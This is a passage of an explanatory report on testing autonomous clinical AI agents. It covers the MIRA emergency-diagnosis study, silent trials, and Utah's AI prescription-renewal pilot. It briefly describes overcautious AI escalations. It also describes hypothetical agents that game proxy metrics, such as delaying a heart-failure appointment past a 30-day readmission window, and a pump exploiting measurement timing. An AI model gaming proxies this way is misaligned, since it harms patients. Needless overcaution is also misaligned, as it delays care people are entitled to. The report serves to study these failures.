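MIRA, an agent built on GPT-4o, has probably had the most complete sandbox test so far. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) tested it on 574 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. Each patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel), pancreatitis, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), a urinary tract infection or pancreatic cancer.

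MIRA starts with only the patient's main symptom. It questions a simulated patient, whose answers come from the history in the real patient's notes. It can also examine the patient, order blood tests and scans, prescribe drugs and schedule operations, using 11 tools with more than 85,000 options between them. The sandbox returns the results from the real record, and the case ends when MIRA admits the patient with a diagnosis.

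Two groups of physicians worked on 311 of the cases through a similar interface. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of these correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group that included four junior doctors. Across all 574 cases, its accuracy was 88.9%, ranging from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia.

MIRA gathered more information than the board-certified physicians, ordering 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records compared with their 28.3%. The interface may have contributed to this gap. It had no ready-made panels, such as a full blood count, so the physicians had to tick each measurement separately, which is tedious for a person but easy for a model.

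A board-certified physician then reviewed MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients, looking for six kinds of danger. The physician found no serious drug interactions, no doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys, no conflicts with allergies, no unsafe opioid prescriptions and no dangerous use of drugs that can disturb the heart rhythm. The physician did find three cases of duplicated treatment but considered them all clinically reasonable, though the instructions could have been clearer.

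A finding of no danger depends on what the reviewer was looking for. A separate check of the same patients' 468 prescriptions found that 11 had the wrong numerical dose and 15 the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. The paper doesn't report how much harm these errors could have done. The safety review also counted a prescription as "likely safe" when nothing in the record contradicted it, even though a record can leave out an allergy.

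To test admission decisions, the researchers wrote 80 cases of pneumonia or pulmonary embolism based on 20 real ones. A modified version of MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed to stay in hospital and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. Wrongly admitting a patient is safer for that patient than wrongly sending them home, but these errors would fill beds.

The last tests changed how the simulated patient behaved. The researchers ran 80 cases in each of six conditions, including one where the patient was very anxious, one where the patient was convinced of having cancer and one where the patient could speak only French. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 10 percentage points, with the largest drop in the condition they call "sex bias". None of the changes was statistically significant after a correction for testing six conditions, and Ferber and colleagues conclude that MIRA's performance was stable.

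That conclusion is too strong. The 95% confidence interval for the largest drop runs from 2.5 to 17.5 points, and a non-significant result from only eighty cases doesn't rule out a serious effect.

### What the MIRA study leaves out

The study covers only eight diagnoses, so an agent with a dangerous gap in its knowledge of strokes would score just as well. People also come to real emergency departments with several problems at once, or with nothing seriously wrong.

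The researchers' case selection probably also made the cases easier. They left out patients who had entered hospital with a completely different diagnosis, because the information needed for the right one might not have been available yet. This is a sensible way to ensure that each case has an answer, but it also removes many patients whose early symptoms were misleading. They also excluded 26 cases because the record lacked information needed for a diagnosis. A working agent will encounter such patients and should abstain or call a doctor when it does.

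The simulated patients have a similar weakness. Their histories come from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. By then the doctor usually knows the diagnosis, and so knows which symptoms were worth recording. The researchers checked 933 conversations and found that the patient never revealed the diagnosis too early, but the histories may still contain fewer distracting details than a frightened person's own account.

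GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of the records, which come from MIMIC-IV, a database that approved researchers can download. Ferber and colleagues think this is unlikely but can't exclude it, and they suggest treating the results as a possible upper limit.

Finally, the sandbox can't show what MIRA's treatment would have done, because a wrong dose doesn't change the next blood test result unless somebody programs that effect.

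### The rule of three

Finding no dangerous drug interactions in 56 patients sounds reassuring. How reassuring should it be?

Suppose the true rate of some error is *p*. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

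*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, if no events occur in *n* cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. For 56 patients, that limit is about 5%, so the review can't rule out an agent that makes a dangerous prescription of this kind for one patient in 20.

(For the 933 conversations without an early diagnosis, the rule gives 0.3%. The paper gives 0.4% because it uses a two-sided interval, for which the limit is about 3.7/*n*.)

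The last column of the next table shows how easily a small test can miss a rare error.

| Cases with no events | Upper limit on the true rate | Chance of seeing none if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | About 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost 0 |

An agent that kills one patient in 1,000 would pass a 56-patient test 95% of the time. If it then handled 2,000 prescriptions a day, it would kill about two people a day.

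The rule also applies only if the test cases resemble the ones the agent will handle. The limit is much higher for a small group, such as patients with a drug allergy, as it was in the drug trial that included only 15 people with kidney failure.

Testers can study a rare danger with fewer cases if they build every case to include it. Suppose one patient in 100 is allergic to the drug an agent would normally choose. If the agent makes no mistakes on 300 cases that all have this allergy, its error rate for such patients is probably below 1%, so this particular mistake should affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients overall. Testers would need 30,000 ordinary cases to show the same thing, but this method only works for dangers that somebody has thought of.

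### How to design a stress test for each failure

A stress test changes one thing about a case and keeps the rest the same. For example, the study of ChatGPT Health added a friend's reassuring comment to the patient's message. Testing for each of the four failures requires a different change.

Testers can find knowledge gaps by checking the system's answers against an independent source. The heparin pump was trained on records that often left out bleeds, so testing it on more of those records would hide the problem. Doctors could instead read the full notes of several hundred patients and look for bleeds that nobody had coded. If 12% of the patients bled and the pump predicted 5%, it would be underestimating the risk by more than half. The sample should include plenty of patients from small groups.

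Developers often set aside a random sample of patients for testing. These patients come from the same hospitals as the training data, with the same scanners and laboratories, so the test can't show how the system handles distribution shift, where data at a new hospital differ from the training data. It is better to train on all but one hospital and test on the one left out. With five hospitals, developers can do this five times, leaving out a different one each time.

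Suppose the error rates at five hospitals are 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 24%. The average is 12.4%, but the 24% matters more because the next customer may resemble the fifth hospital. The developers should find out what is different about that hospital before they sell the system.

Testing on records the model hasn't seen is harder with a language model that somebody else trained, because the hospital can't control what was in the training data. The hospital can use records made after the model's training ended, or records that have never been shared outside the hospital.

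**Missing context: remove a fact.** Take the patient on heparin who fell and hit his head, and move the fall to different places.

| Where the fall appears | What the pump should do |
|---|---|
| In the data it receives | Leave the rate alone |
| In a note it has to open | Open the note and leave the rate alone |
| Only in the nurse's memory | Ask the nurse before changing the rate |
| There was no fall | Raise the rate, after asking if necessary |

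The last version is needed because a pump that never raised the rate would pass the other three. The pattern of failures shows whether the pump's problem is in reading the notes, requesting information or using the facts it has.

If nobody knows about the fall, the case looks the same as one without a fall, so testers can't reasonably expect a different decision. They can still check whether the increase is small enough for staff to notice a problem before it does serious harm.

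**Tests for goal mismatch** need cases in which the proxy conflicts with the patient's interest. In most cases, the two agree. Suppose the plan that avoids a readmission within 30 days is also the best plan for 95 patients in 100. An agent that optimizes only the readmission figure will choose correctly for those 95 and score very well. Only cases like the other five can reveal the mismatch, so testers should write many more of them.

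Testers can run the case of a man whose heart failure will get worse on day 27, both with and without an instruction to keep 30-day readmissions low. If the instruction moves his appointment from day 27 to day 31, the objective caused the harm.

If training has built the objective into the model, removing the instruction won't work, but testers can compare the agent's choices with those of clinicians told to consider only the patient. If a system exploits the timing of a measurement, as the heparin pump did, testers can take extra measurements at times it can't predict.

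### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system receives live patient data, but the hospital hides the system's outputs from the clinicians treating those patients. Researchers later compare the outputs with what happened to the patients. Bad advice can't affect care, but the data are as late, incomplete and oddly formatted as they would be in normal use.

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, recommend testing on representative, consecutive patients. "Consecutive" means that researchers include everyone who arrives. The MIRA study instead had to pick suitable cases afterwards.

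In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model they had built to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a build-up of urine, had an obstruction. The model's AUC was 0.90 in earlier tests but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance.

The researchers found that the infants' ages, the proportion with the problem in the left rather than the right kidney, and the image format had all changed. The earlier tests had missed these distribution shifts. After the researchers corrected for them, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data. If the hospital had relied on the original result, which looked very good, clinicians would have received useless predictions.

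Silent trials work better for a model that makes one prediction than for an agent that takes a series of actions. Suppose an agent would ask about chest pain, but the doctor orders a scan instead. The agent never gets its answer, and everything that follows depends on the doctor's choice. Researchers can check what the agent would do next at each point, but they can't observe the full sequence of actions it would have taken.

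Silent trials also can't measure how clinicians would respond to the agent, including any automation bias, because the clinicians don't see its outputs.

Sample size is a problem here too. A hospital with 50 suitable cases a day would need 60 days to reach 3,000. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 250 hours, and even if reviewers found no serious errors, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Some failures will appear only once the agent's decisions take effect, which is the reason to introduce it in stages under close review, as in Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals.

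## Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use its AI to renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the programme, can agree with the licensing regulator not to enforce particular rules against a company for a limited time, so that the state can collect evidence. (Utah calls this a "regulatory sandbox", but the patients and prescriptions are real.)

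The waiver covers only state rules. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

### How a renewal works

Doctronic's proposal forms part of Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties had signed by late October 2025 despite its title. A renewal works like this:

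1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks the name.
3. The software queries Surescripts, a network that provides patients' prescription histories. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a physician.
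4. The AI asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent blood tests.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. It has to refer a case to a physician when it finds conflicting information, when the case is too complex, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

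Some of these checks would stop errors described earlier. The woman whose AI-written note wrongly listed nifedipine could not have renewed it through Doctronic, because she would have had no bottle or label to photograph. But step 4 relies on the patient's answers, and patients often don't know which facts matter.

### The three phases

The agreement reduces human review in stages.

| Phase | Patients | Review |
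|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | A physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | A physician checks every renewal afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | Physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports instead that the company checks only a 10% sample in phase two. If that were right, no physician would ever review the renewals for about 900 of the next 1,000 patients. The signed agreement is the better source, unless the state has since changed this part of it.

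The state has changed the rule for leaving phase one. Each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must approve the move, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If those are the groups, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

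This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of blood-pressure drugs are little evidence of how well the system renews antidepressants. But even 250 renewals without a serious error would be compatible with a true error rate as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. Common drugs could also fill most of a group's quota, so a rarely used heart drug might reach phase two after only a few checks.

### The Medical Licensing Board's demand

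On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that the board learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this assessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

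The American College of Physicians raised a similar concern in a letter to the board's chair. It pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition, and it opposed letting an AI system approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It argued mainly that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Officials added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the board's role is advisory. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data, and the two sides have since set up a working group.

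The state's reply answers the concern about patients in April, but not the concern about later phases, when a drug can reach the patient before any physician has looked at the case. The important question for those phases is whether the AI has enough information to do the reassessment the board described.

### Dispensing history and the full record

Doctronic gets a patient's dispensing history from Surescripts, but not necessarily the full health record. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the company should have to obtain that record too. The table uses examples from the memorandum.

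| What the record may show | Why it matters | What the dispensing history may show |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening kidney function | Metformin, a diabetes drug, can become unsafe | Regular refills |
| A new pregnancy | Some drugs can harm the fetus | Regular refills |
| A new diagnosis of bipolar disorder | Some antidepressants can trigger mania | Regular refills |
| A doctor stopped the drug at a recent visit | The patient should no longer take it | A prescription that still looks active |

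Asking patients good questions could fill some of these gaps. A patient who knows she is pregnant can say so, but someone whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel well and not know about the problem.

The office argues that requiring Doctronic to get the full record would hold it to a higher standard than doctors and pharmacists, who often renew prescriptions without one. Doctors covering for a colleague approve refill requests from a queue, sometimes with little review of each request. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. In Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own files, without the prescriber's approval.

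That is a fair argument against demanding perfect information. But the office acknowledges that there is little precise national data on how closely doctors review each renewal, which is the most important comparison. It also concedes that the other settings have information Doctronic lacks. An emergency doctor examines the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Most importantly, it accepts that incomplete information matters most in chronic care, which is what the pilot covers.

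The memorandum sets out three options:

- **Option A** would require Doctronic either to retrieve the record or to give the patient a free telehealth appointment and start a new record.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend one of these on the patient's first or second visit. A patient could decline both, and Doctronic would record the reason.
- **Option C** would leave the rules as they were.

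The office recommended Option B. It worried that Option A would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. However, those people could still have qualified through the free appointment, so Option A would probably have excluded far fewer than 22%. (The appointment wouldn't recover old test results, but a doctor could order new ones.)

The office also argued that the approved list already excludes the drugs for which a record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is the weakest part of its case, because the list includes metformin and several cholesterol-lowering statins, and the memorandum itself says blood tests are relevant for these drugs. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests.

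### Rules for riskier drugs

The same memorandum proposed extra rules for some of the drugs on the list.

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove them from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding | Ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and medical procedures, and escalate after any "yes"; supply only 30 days at first; require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and reviews twice a year after that |
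| Methylprednisolone and prednisone, which reduce inflammation | Never renew a short tapering course automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

The state's FAQ confirms that flecainide is off the list, along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. The changes to the agreement that it mentions don't include the other proposals.

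The required blood tests are a sensible response to missing context because they don't depend on the AI detecting a problem. If the result isn't on file, the patient doesn't get an automatic renewal. The screening questions are less complete. Those proposed for apixaban don't ask about a recent fall or head injury, which is the information the heparin pump lacked, so they would catch the injury only if the patient already had symptoms or bleeding.

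### Results from the first five months

The state published a data sheet in May. The table applies the percentages that Fierce Healthcare reported from it to 1,000 requests.

| Result | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 72% | 720 |
| The first reviewer agreed | 91% of those | 655 |
| The first or second reviewer agreed | 97% of those | 698 |
| The AI escalated the case | 28% | 280 |
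| The reviewer considered the escalation overly cautious | 31% of those | 87 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give the number of cases, so the figures are hard to interpret. If the AI recommended 100 renewals, the 95% confidence interval for the 97% figure would run from about 92% to 99%. With 1,000 renewals, it would run from 96% to 98%.

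The scoring method behind the 97% figure also favored the AI. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had asked for more information, and approval from either counted as agreement, so a second review could raise the score but never lower it. If both physicians had needed to approve, the figure would have been at most 91%.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first reviewers wanted information such as confirmatory laboratory results. The 97% therefore includes some cases in which one physician thought an important fact might be missing.

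A deeper problem with using agreement to measure safety is that the physicians may lack the same information as the AI. Suppose 1,000 patients ask to renew metformin, and hospital records show that 20 of them now have kidney function too poor to take it safely. The patients don't mention this, and it isn't in their dispensing history. The AI approves all 1,000 renewals. Two physicians who see only what the AI gathered approve them too, so agreement is 100% even though 20 patients get a drug they shouldn't take.

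Automation bias could raise agreement further if the physicians see the AI's recommendation before deciding. A better test would give them the full record and hide the AI's decision. Even then, somebody would have to follow the patients to find out whether the renewals harmed them.

The results also include no comparison with ordinary renewals, so they can't show whether the AI or a doctor is safer. They therefore can't support the claim by Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which Becker's Hospital Review reported in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

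About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and the physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to break the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

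This is mildly reassuring, but physicians were approving every prescription, so the record reflects their work as well as the AI's. A patient whose kidneys got worse months after a renewal might also never connect the two.

### Tuning the system to approve more

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more drugs, given how many escalations the reviewers considered too cautious. This could help patients, since an unnecessary escalation may delay a drug they need, but it could also create a goal mismatch.

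In a hypothetical example with invented figures, Doctronic loosens its rules. For every 1,000 requests, the AI now approves 60 of the 87 it had escalated needlessly, but also 10 it had been right to escalate.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals the AI recommends | 720 | 790 |
| Renewals the first reviewer agrees with | 655 | 715 |
| Agreement | 91.0% | 90.5% |

The new version raises the approval rate by 7 percentage points and barely changes agreement, but it makes 10 more wrong renewals. If a wrong renewal is more than six times as bad as a needless escalation, the new version leaves patients worse off overall.

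The agreement makes the AI's approval rate a benchmark from phase one and adds renewal time in phase three. It sets no target for either, but a company that wants to show progress has a reason to improve both. The state's FAQ says agreements are written so that companies gain nothing by escalating less. That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's fee. Becker's Hospital Review put it at $4 per renewal at launch, and a few minutes of a physician's time probably cost more than that.

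The state seems aware of the danger. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, it calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says the office isn't rushing to reduce it.

### Knowledge gaps and distribution shift

The agreement figures are more useful for finding knowledge gaps. If the AI didn't know that two drugs interact, a physician who saw both on the patient's list could catch the mistake without more information. The short list of approved drugs also makes the AI's knowledge easier to check than a general medical agent's.

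Distribution shift is a bigger concern. Before launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, but its top diagnosis matched only 81% of the time. Urgent care mostly involves new problems, whereas a renewal depends on how a long-standing illness has changed, so the study is weak evidence of how well the AI handles renewals.

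The cases may also keep changing. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, hopes to add more drugs once the system has proved safe, possibly including injectable diabetes drugs. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original version received. Requiring 250 prescriptions in each group would offer little protection if Doctronic could add a new drug to a group that had already passed.

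### Independent review and newer pilots

In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the pilot for having no plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent evaluation, but its FAQ, still online in late October, gave no results from it and no date for phase two. The FAQ listed the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026, with any extension requiring a new decision by the office.

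On 5 October, Utah announced further pilots covering prescription renewals, acne care and postpartum physical therapy (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The new renewal service, from a company called August AI, also checks requests against Surescripts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), so it has the same gaps in its dispensing history as the earlier service.

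The rules for the acne pilot, which lets an AI start new treatments, are stricter. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To advance to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. Doctronic's results from its first five months would meet the 95% threshold if approval by either reviewer counted, but not if only the first reviewer's approval counted.

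## The argument for testing before deployment, and the objections

A stricter policy than Utah's would demand evidence that an agent is safe before it treats its first patient. The argument for that policy has four premises:

1. The ways in which clinical agents fail are foreseeable in kind.
2. Tests can find many of these failures before anyone uses the system.
3. Failures that come to light only in use harm patients, and they repeat at every site that runs the system.
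4. Testing costs less than the harm it prevents.

### Supporters and critics

Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, warn that without independent research, "careful review may not occur until patients suffer harm". They want studies of how agents recognise their limits and hand cases over to doctors. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), Basile Njei of Yale says he thinks such agents need the same rigour as other healthcare products, including tests in clinics as well as simulations.

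Hardly anyone opposes testing outright. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rigorous evaluation but warns the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and give other countries the lead. It also wants the FDA to judge a device on specific tasks, such as recognising when to escalate, instead of its general "competency". Goodman and Morgan quote a blunter view from Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner in January, who said the agency should "get out of the way".

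The real disagreement is therefore about how much evidence to demand, and when.

### Foreseeing the failures

Challen and colleagues listed most of the relevant problems in 2019, before language models entered hospitals. Managed Healthcare Executive gives a typical example, in which an algorithm without information about a patient's kidney failure recommends fluids and an antibiotic, a treatment that would be fatal. Anyone familiar with the problem of missing context could predict this kind of error and write a test for it.

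Nobody can predict every instance of failure. The FDA, quoted in Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), points out that nobody tests human clinicians on every scenario either. The list of four sources of failure is also incomplete, since about half the failures in χ-Bench were errors in carrying out the task. The premise can therefore guide the design of tests, but a system that passes them could still fail in a way nobody thought of.

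### Tests and real practice

Simulated patients are easier to deal with than real ones, so a good result in a simulation may not carry over to a clinic. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* goes further, arguing that a medical student with perfect exam scores still needs years of supervised residency because judgement develops through making uncertain decisions and living with the results. It adds that an exam can't establish who will be responsible for any harm.

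The best reply is that a test can be valuable even if passing it proves little. An agent that misses an emergency when a cooperative simulated patient supplies every fact will probably miss it when a confused patient leaves some out. Failures can also mislead, as the dispute over ChatGPT Health's forced one-letter answers showed. Some tests also closely resemble clinical practice. The silent trial of the infant kidney model exposed the collapse in the model's performance before any clinician saw a prediction.

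The comparison with residency also supports testing, because medical schools require students to pass exams before residency even though residency teaches more. The point about accountability is correct, but it is a reason to settle who is liable, which hospitals and lawmakers can do alongside testing.

Deciding what counts as a pass is a harder problem. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers the FDA's suggested methods reasonable, including trials on past records, silent trials and standardised patients. But she notes that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should set the requirements behind a pass mark when a device's output varies. If developers don't fix the pass mark in advance, they can look at the results and then choose one that the system meets.

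### Systems that change after testing

An agent can change even if nobody retrains its model. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists other parts developers may alter, including the prompts, retrieval method, guardrails and logic that coordinates the steps. The model may also belong to another company, which can update it on its own schedule. James Hennessy, a lawyer interviewed by Managed Healthcare Executive, says an agent the FDA approves in January might work quite differently by July.

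Passing a test in January is weak evidence that a system is still safe in December, because the small risk from each update adds up. If each monthly update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

The natural reply is to test every version and keep the old one running until the new one passes. If automated tests catch 80% of the faults, the chance that at least one gets through in a year of monthly updates falls to 1 − 0.99¹², or 11%. These tests can run overnight, but developers could not run a three-month silent trial for every monthly update, so they would have to reserve such trials for major changes.

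Regulators already have a tool for this, the *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer describes in advance what it expects to change and how it will check the result, and then doesn't need a new submission for each of those changes. The FDA is also asking how manufacturers should detect changes in other companies' models, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One idea is to let a model's developer voluntarily give the agency a confidential file.

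This reply fails for an agent that rewrites its own instructions between patients, because there is no stable version to test. Njei suggests independent "verifier agents" that check such systems continually. These might help, but a verifier built on the same model could miss the errors that the agent misses. For now, it seems safer to freeze an agent while it treats patients and let it learn only in a sandbox.

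### Failures that repeat

Both the faults and the benefits of a shared model can affect hundreds of hospitals at once. Running an agent at 100 similar hospitals instead of one multiplies the harm or good it does by 100, so scale alone doesn't favour testing. Scale matters mainly because a hospital group can choose to start at one site and learn from it.

Whether a fault reaches patients also depends on supervision. Goodman and Morgan compare the human who monitors an agent to a school principal who hears about a problem only when a student turns up at the office. This kind of supervision works only if the agent recognises when a case is beyond it, and they argue that AI is much worse at this than at passing exams. They also say companies may have little incentive to build more cautious systems unless regulators push them.

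### The cost of delay

Testing can also harm patients by keeping a good system from them. Goodman and Morgan, who favour more safety research, describe access to American healthcare as "abysmal" and expect AI to make some advice and refills easier to get. Someone with no doctor may have to choose between an imperfect agent and no treatment.

An agent should be compared with present care, including its errors. Suppose clinicians make a harmful mistake in 4% of renewals and an agent does so in 3%. Over 10,000 renewals, the agent would harm 300 people and the clinicians 400. A regulator who rejected the agent because of those 300 injuries would be responsible for 100 additional injuries.

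The strongest reply is that somebody has to measure both the benefit and the harm, and a test against current care would do that. Delay harms patients only if the system is better than the care they have now, and Xu and colleagues found no trial showing this for any of the 29 agents in their evidence map. Utah's early results also lacked a comparison with ordinary renewals.

This doesn't refute the objection, because a lack of evidence for a benefit isn't evidence that there is none. The decision has to depend on estimates of both.

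### When testing first is better

Suppose a hospital can release an agent now or test it first, and that the test sorts harmful systems from sound ones perfectly. Let

- *p* be the probability that the system is harmful;
- *h* be the harm it does each month if so;
- *k* be the number of months until use reveals the harm and the hospital withdraws it;
- *b* be the monthly benefit if the system is sound;
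- *m* be the number of months that testing takes.

Both *h* and *b* are measured against present care. Releasing a harmful system at once costs *h* × *k*, and this happens with probability *p*. Testing a sound system first costs *b* × *m* in lost benefit, with probability 1 − *p*. Testing first is therefore better when

*p* × *h* × *k* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *m*

Suppose *p* = 0.2, *h* = 2, *b* = 1 and *m* = 3. The right side is 0.8 × 1 × 3 = 2.4. If it takes 12 months of use to detect the harm, the left side is 0.2 × 2 × 12 = 4.8, so the hospital should test first. If it takes one month, the left side is 0.4, so the hospital should release the agent now. The two sides are equal at six months.

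*k* is the crux, because two people could agree on every other number and still disagree about testing if one expects problems to show up in weeks and the other expects them to take a year.

### How fast use reveals harm

Some harms show up almost immediately, while others take years. An insulin pump gets a new glucose reading within minutes, but the Michigan results for Epic's first sepsis model came out three years after its release. Merck sold rofecoxib for about five years before a randomised trial prompted its withdrawal. The harm was hard to detect partly because heart attacks are common in people who never took the drug. A structured test found the weakness in ChatGPT Health within two months of its launch, but this is no evidence that ordinary use would have revealed it as fast.

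A rough calculation shows why small harms take so long to notice. Suppose 2% of patients normally end up in hospital, and an agent's mistakes raise that figure. The agent treats 1,000 patients a month, and the hospital compares them with a group of the same size under ordinary care. The table gives the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

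| Admissions with the agent | Patients needed in each group | Time | Extra admissions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | About 1,140 | Just over 1 month | 23 |
| 2.5% | About 13,800 | 14 months | 69 |

The smaller effect does three times as much damage before anyone can be reasonably sure of it. So when the monthly harm *h* is lower, *k* can rise enough to increase the total harm.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that somebody follows every patient and keeps a comparison group. Without that, the hospital might never notice a problem. For an agent that renews drugs for chronic illness, *k* could easily be longer than six months, which favours testing first. If an agent that books appointments makes mistakes, patients will complain within days, so a long trial would probably be a waste.

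But by the same arithmetic, a three-month trial with 3,000 patients would probably miss the smaller effect too, so testers would also need stress tests or direct checks of the agent's decisions.

### Imperfect tests

Now suppose the test catches 70% of harmful systems and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and that a rejected sound system reaches patients after 12 months instead of three. With the other figures unchanged, testing prevents 0.7 × 0.4 × *k* = 0.28*k* of harm. The average delay for a sound system is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.9 months, so the expected loss from delay is 0.8 × 3.9 = 3.12. The break-even point rises from six months to about 11. At *k* = 12, testing first is still better, but only slightly, because it prevents 3.36 of harm and loses 3.12 to delay.

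A weak test can also do more harm than no test if a pass makes staff less watchful. Suppose staff trust a harmful system because it passed, and the harm goes unnoticed for 20 months instead of 12. The expected harm from such systems is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 20 = 2.4. Adding the 3.12 for delay gives 5.52, more than the 4.8 from releasing the agent without any test.

### Staged release, limits and monitoring

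Most serious proposals fall between releasing an agent freely and banning it until it is shown to be safe. Each proposal changes a different part of the inequality.

**Staged release**, as in Utah's phases, exposes fewer patients while people learn about the system. Whether this helps depends on how closely people monitor the system. The table uses the original figures and assumes a perfect test. It also assumes that harm takes 12 months to emerge in ordinary use, but that close review would reveal it in two months.

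| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 4.8 |
| Test for three months, then release | 2.4 |
| Release to 10% of patients for 12 months, without extra review | 9.1 |
| Release to 10% of patients for two months, with close review | 1.5 |

A slow rollout without extra review is the worst choice, because 90% of patients wait a year for a system that is probably sound. With close review, a staged rollout is better than even a perfect test before deployment. But two months of review would reveal only harms that a reviewer can recognise in individual cases, such as a dangerous dose, and would miss a small rise in hospital admissions.

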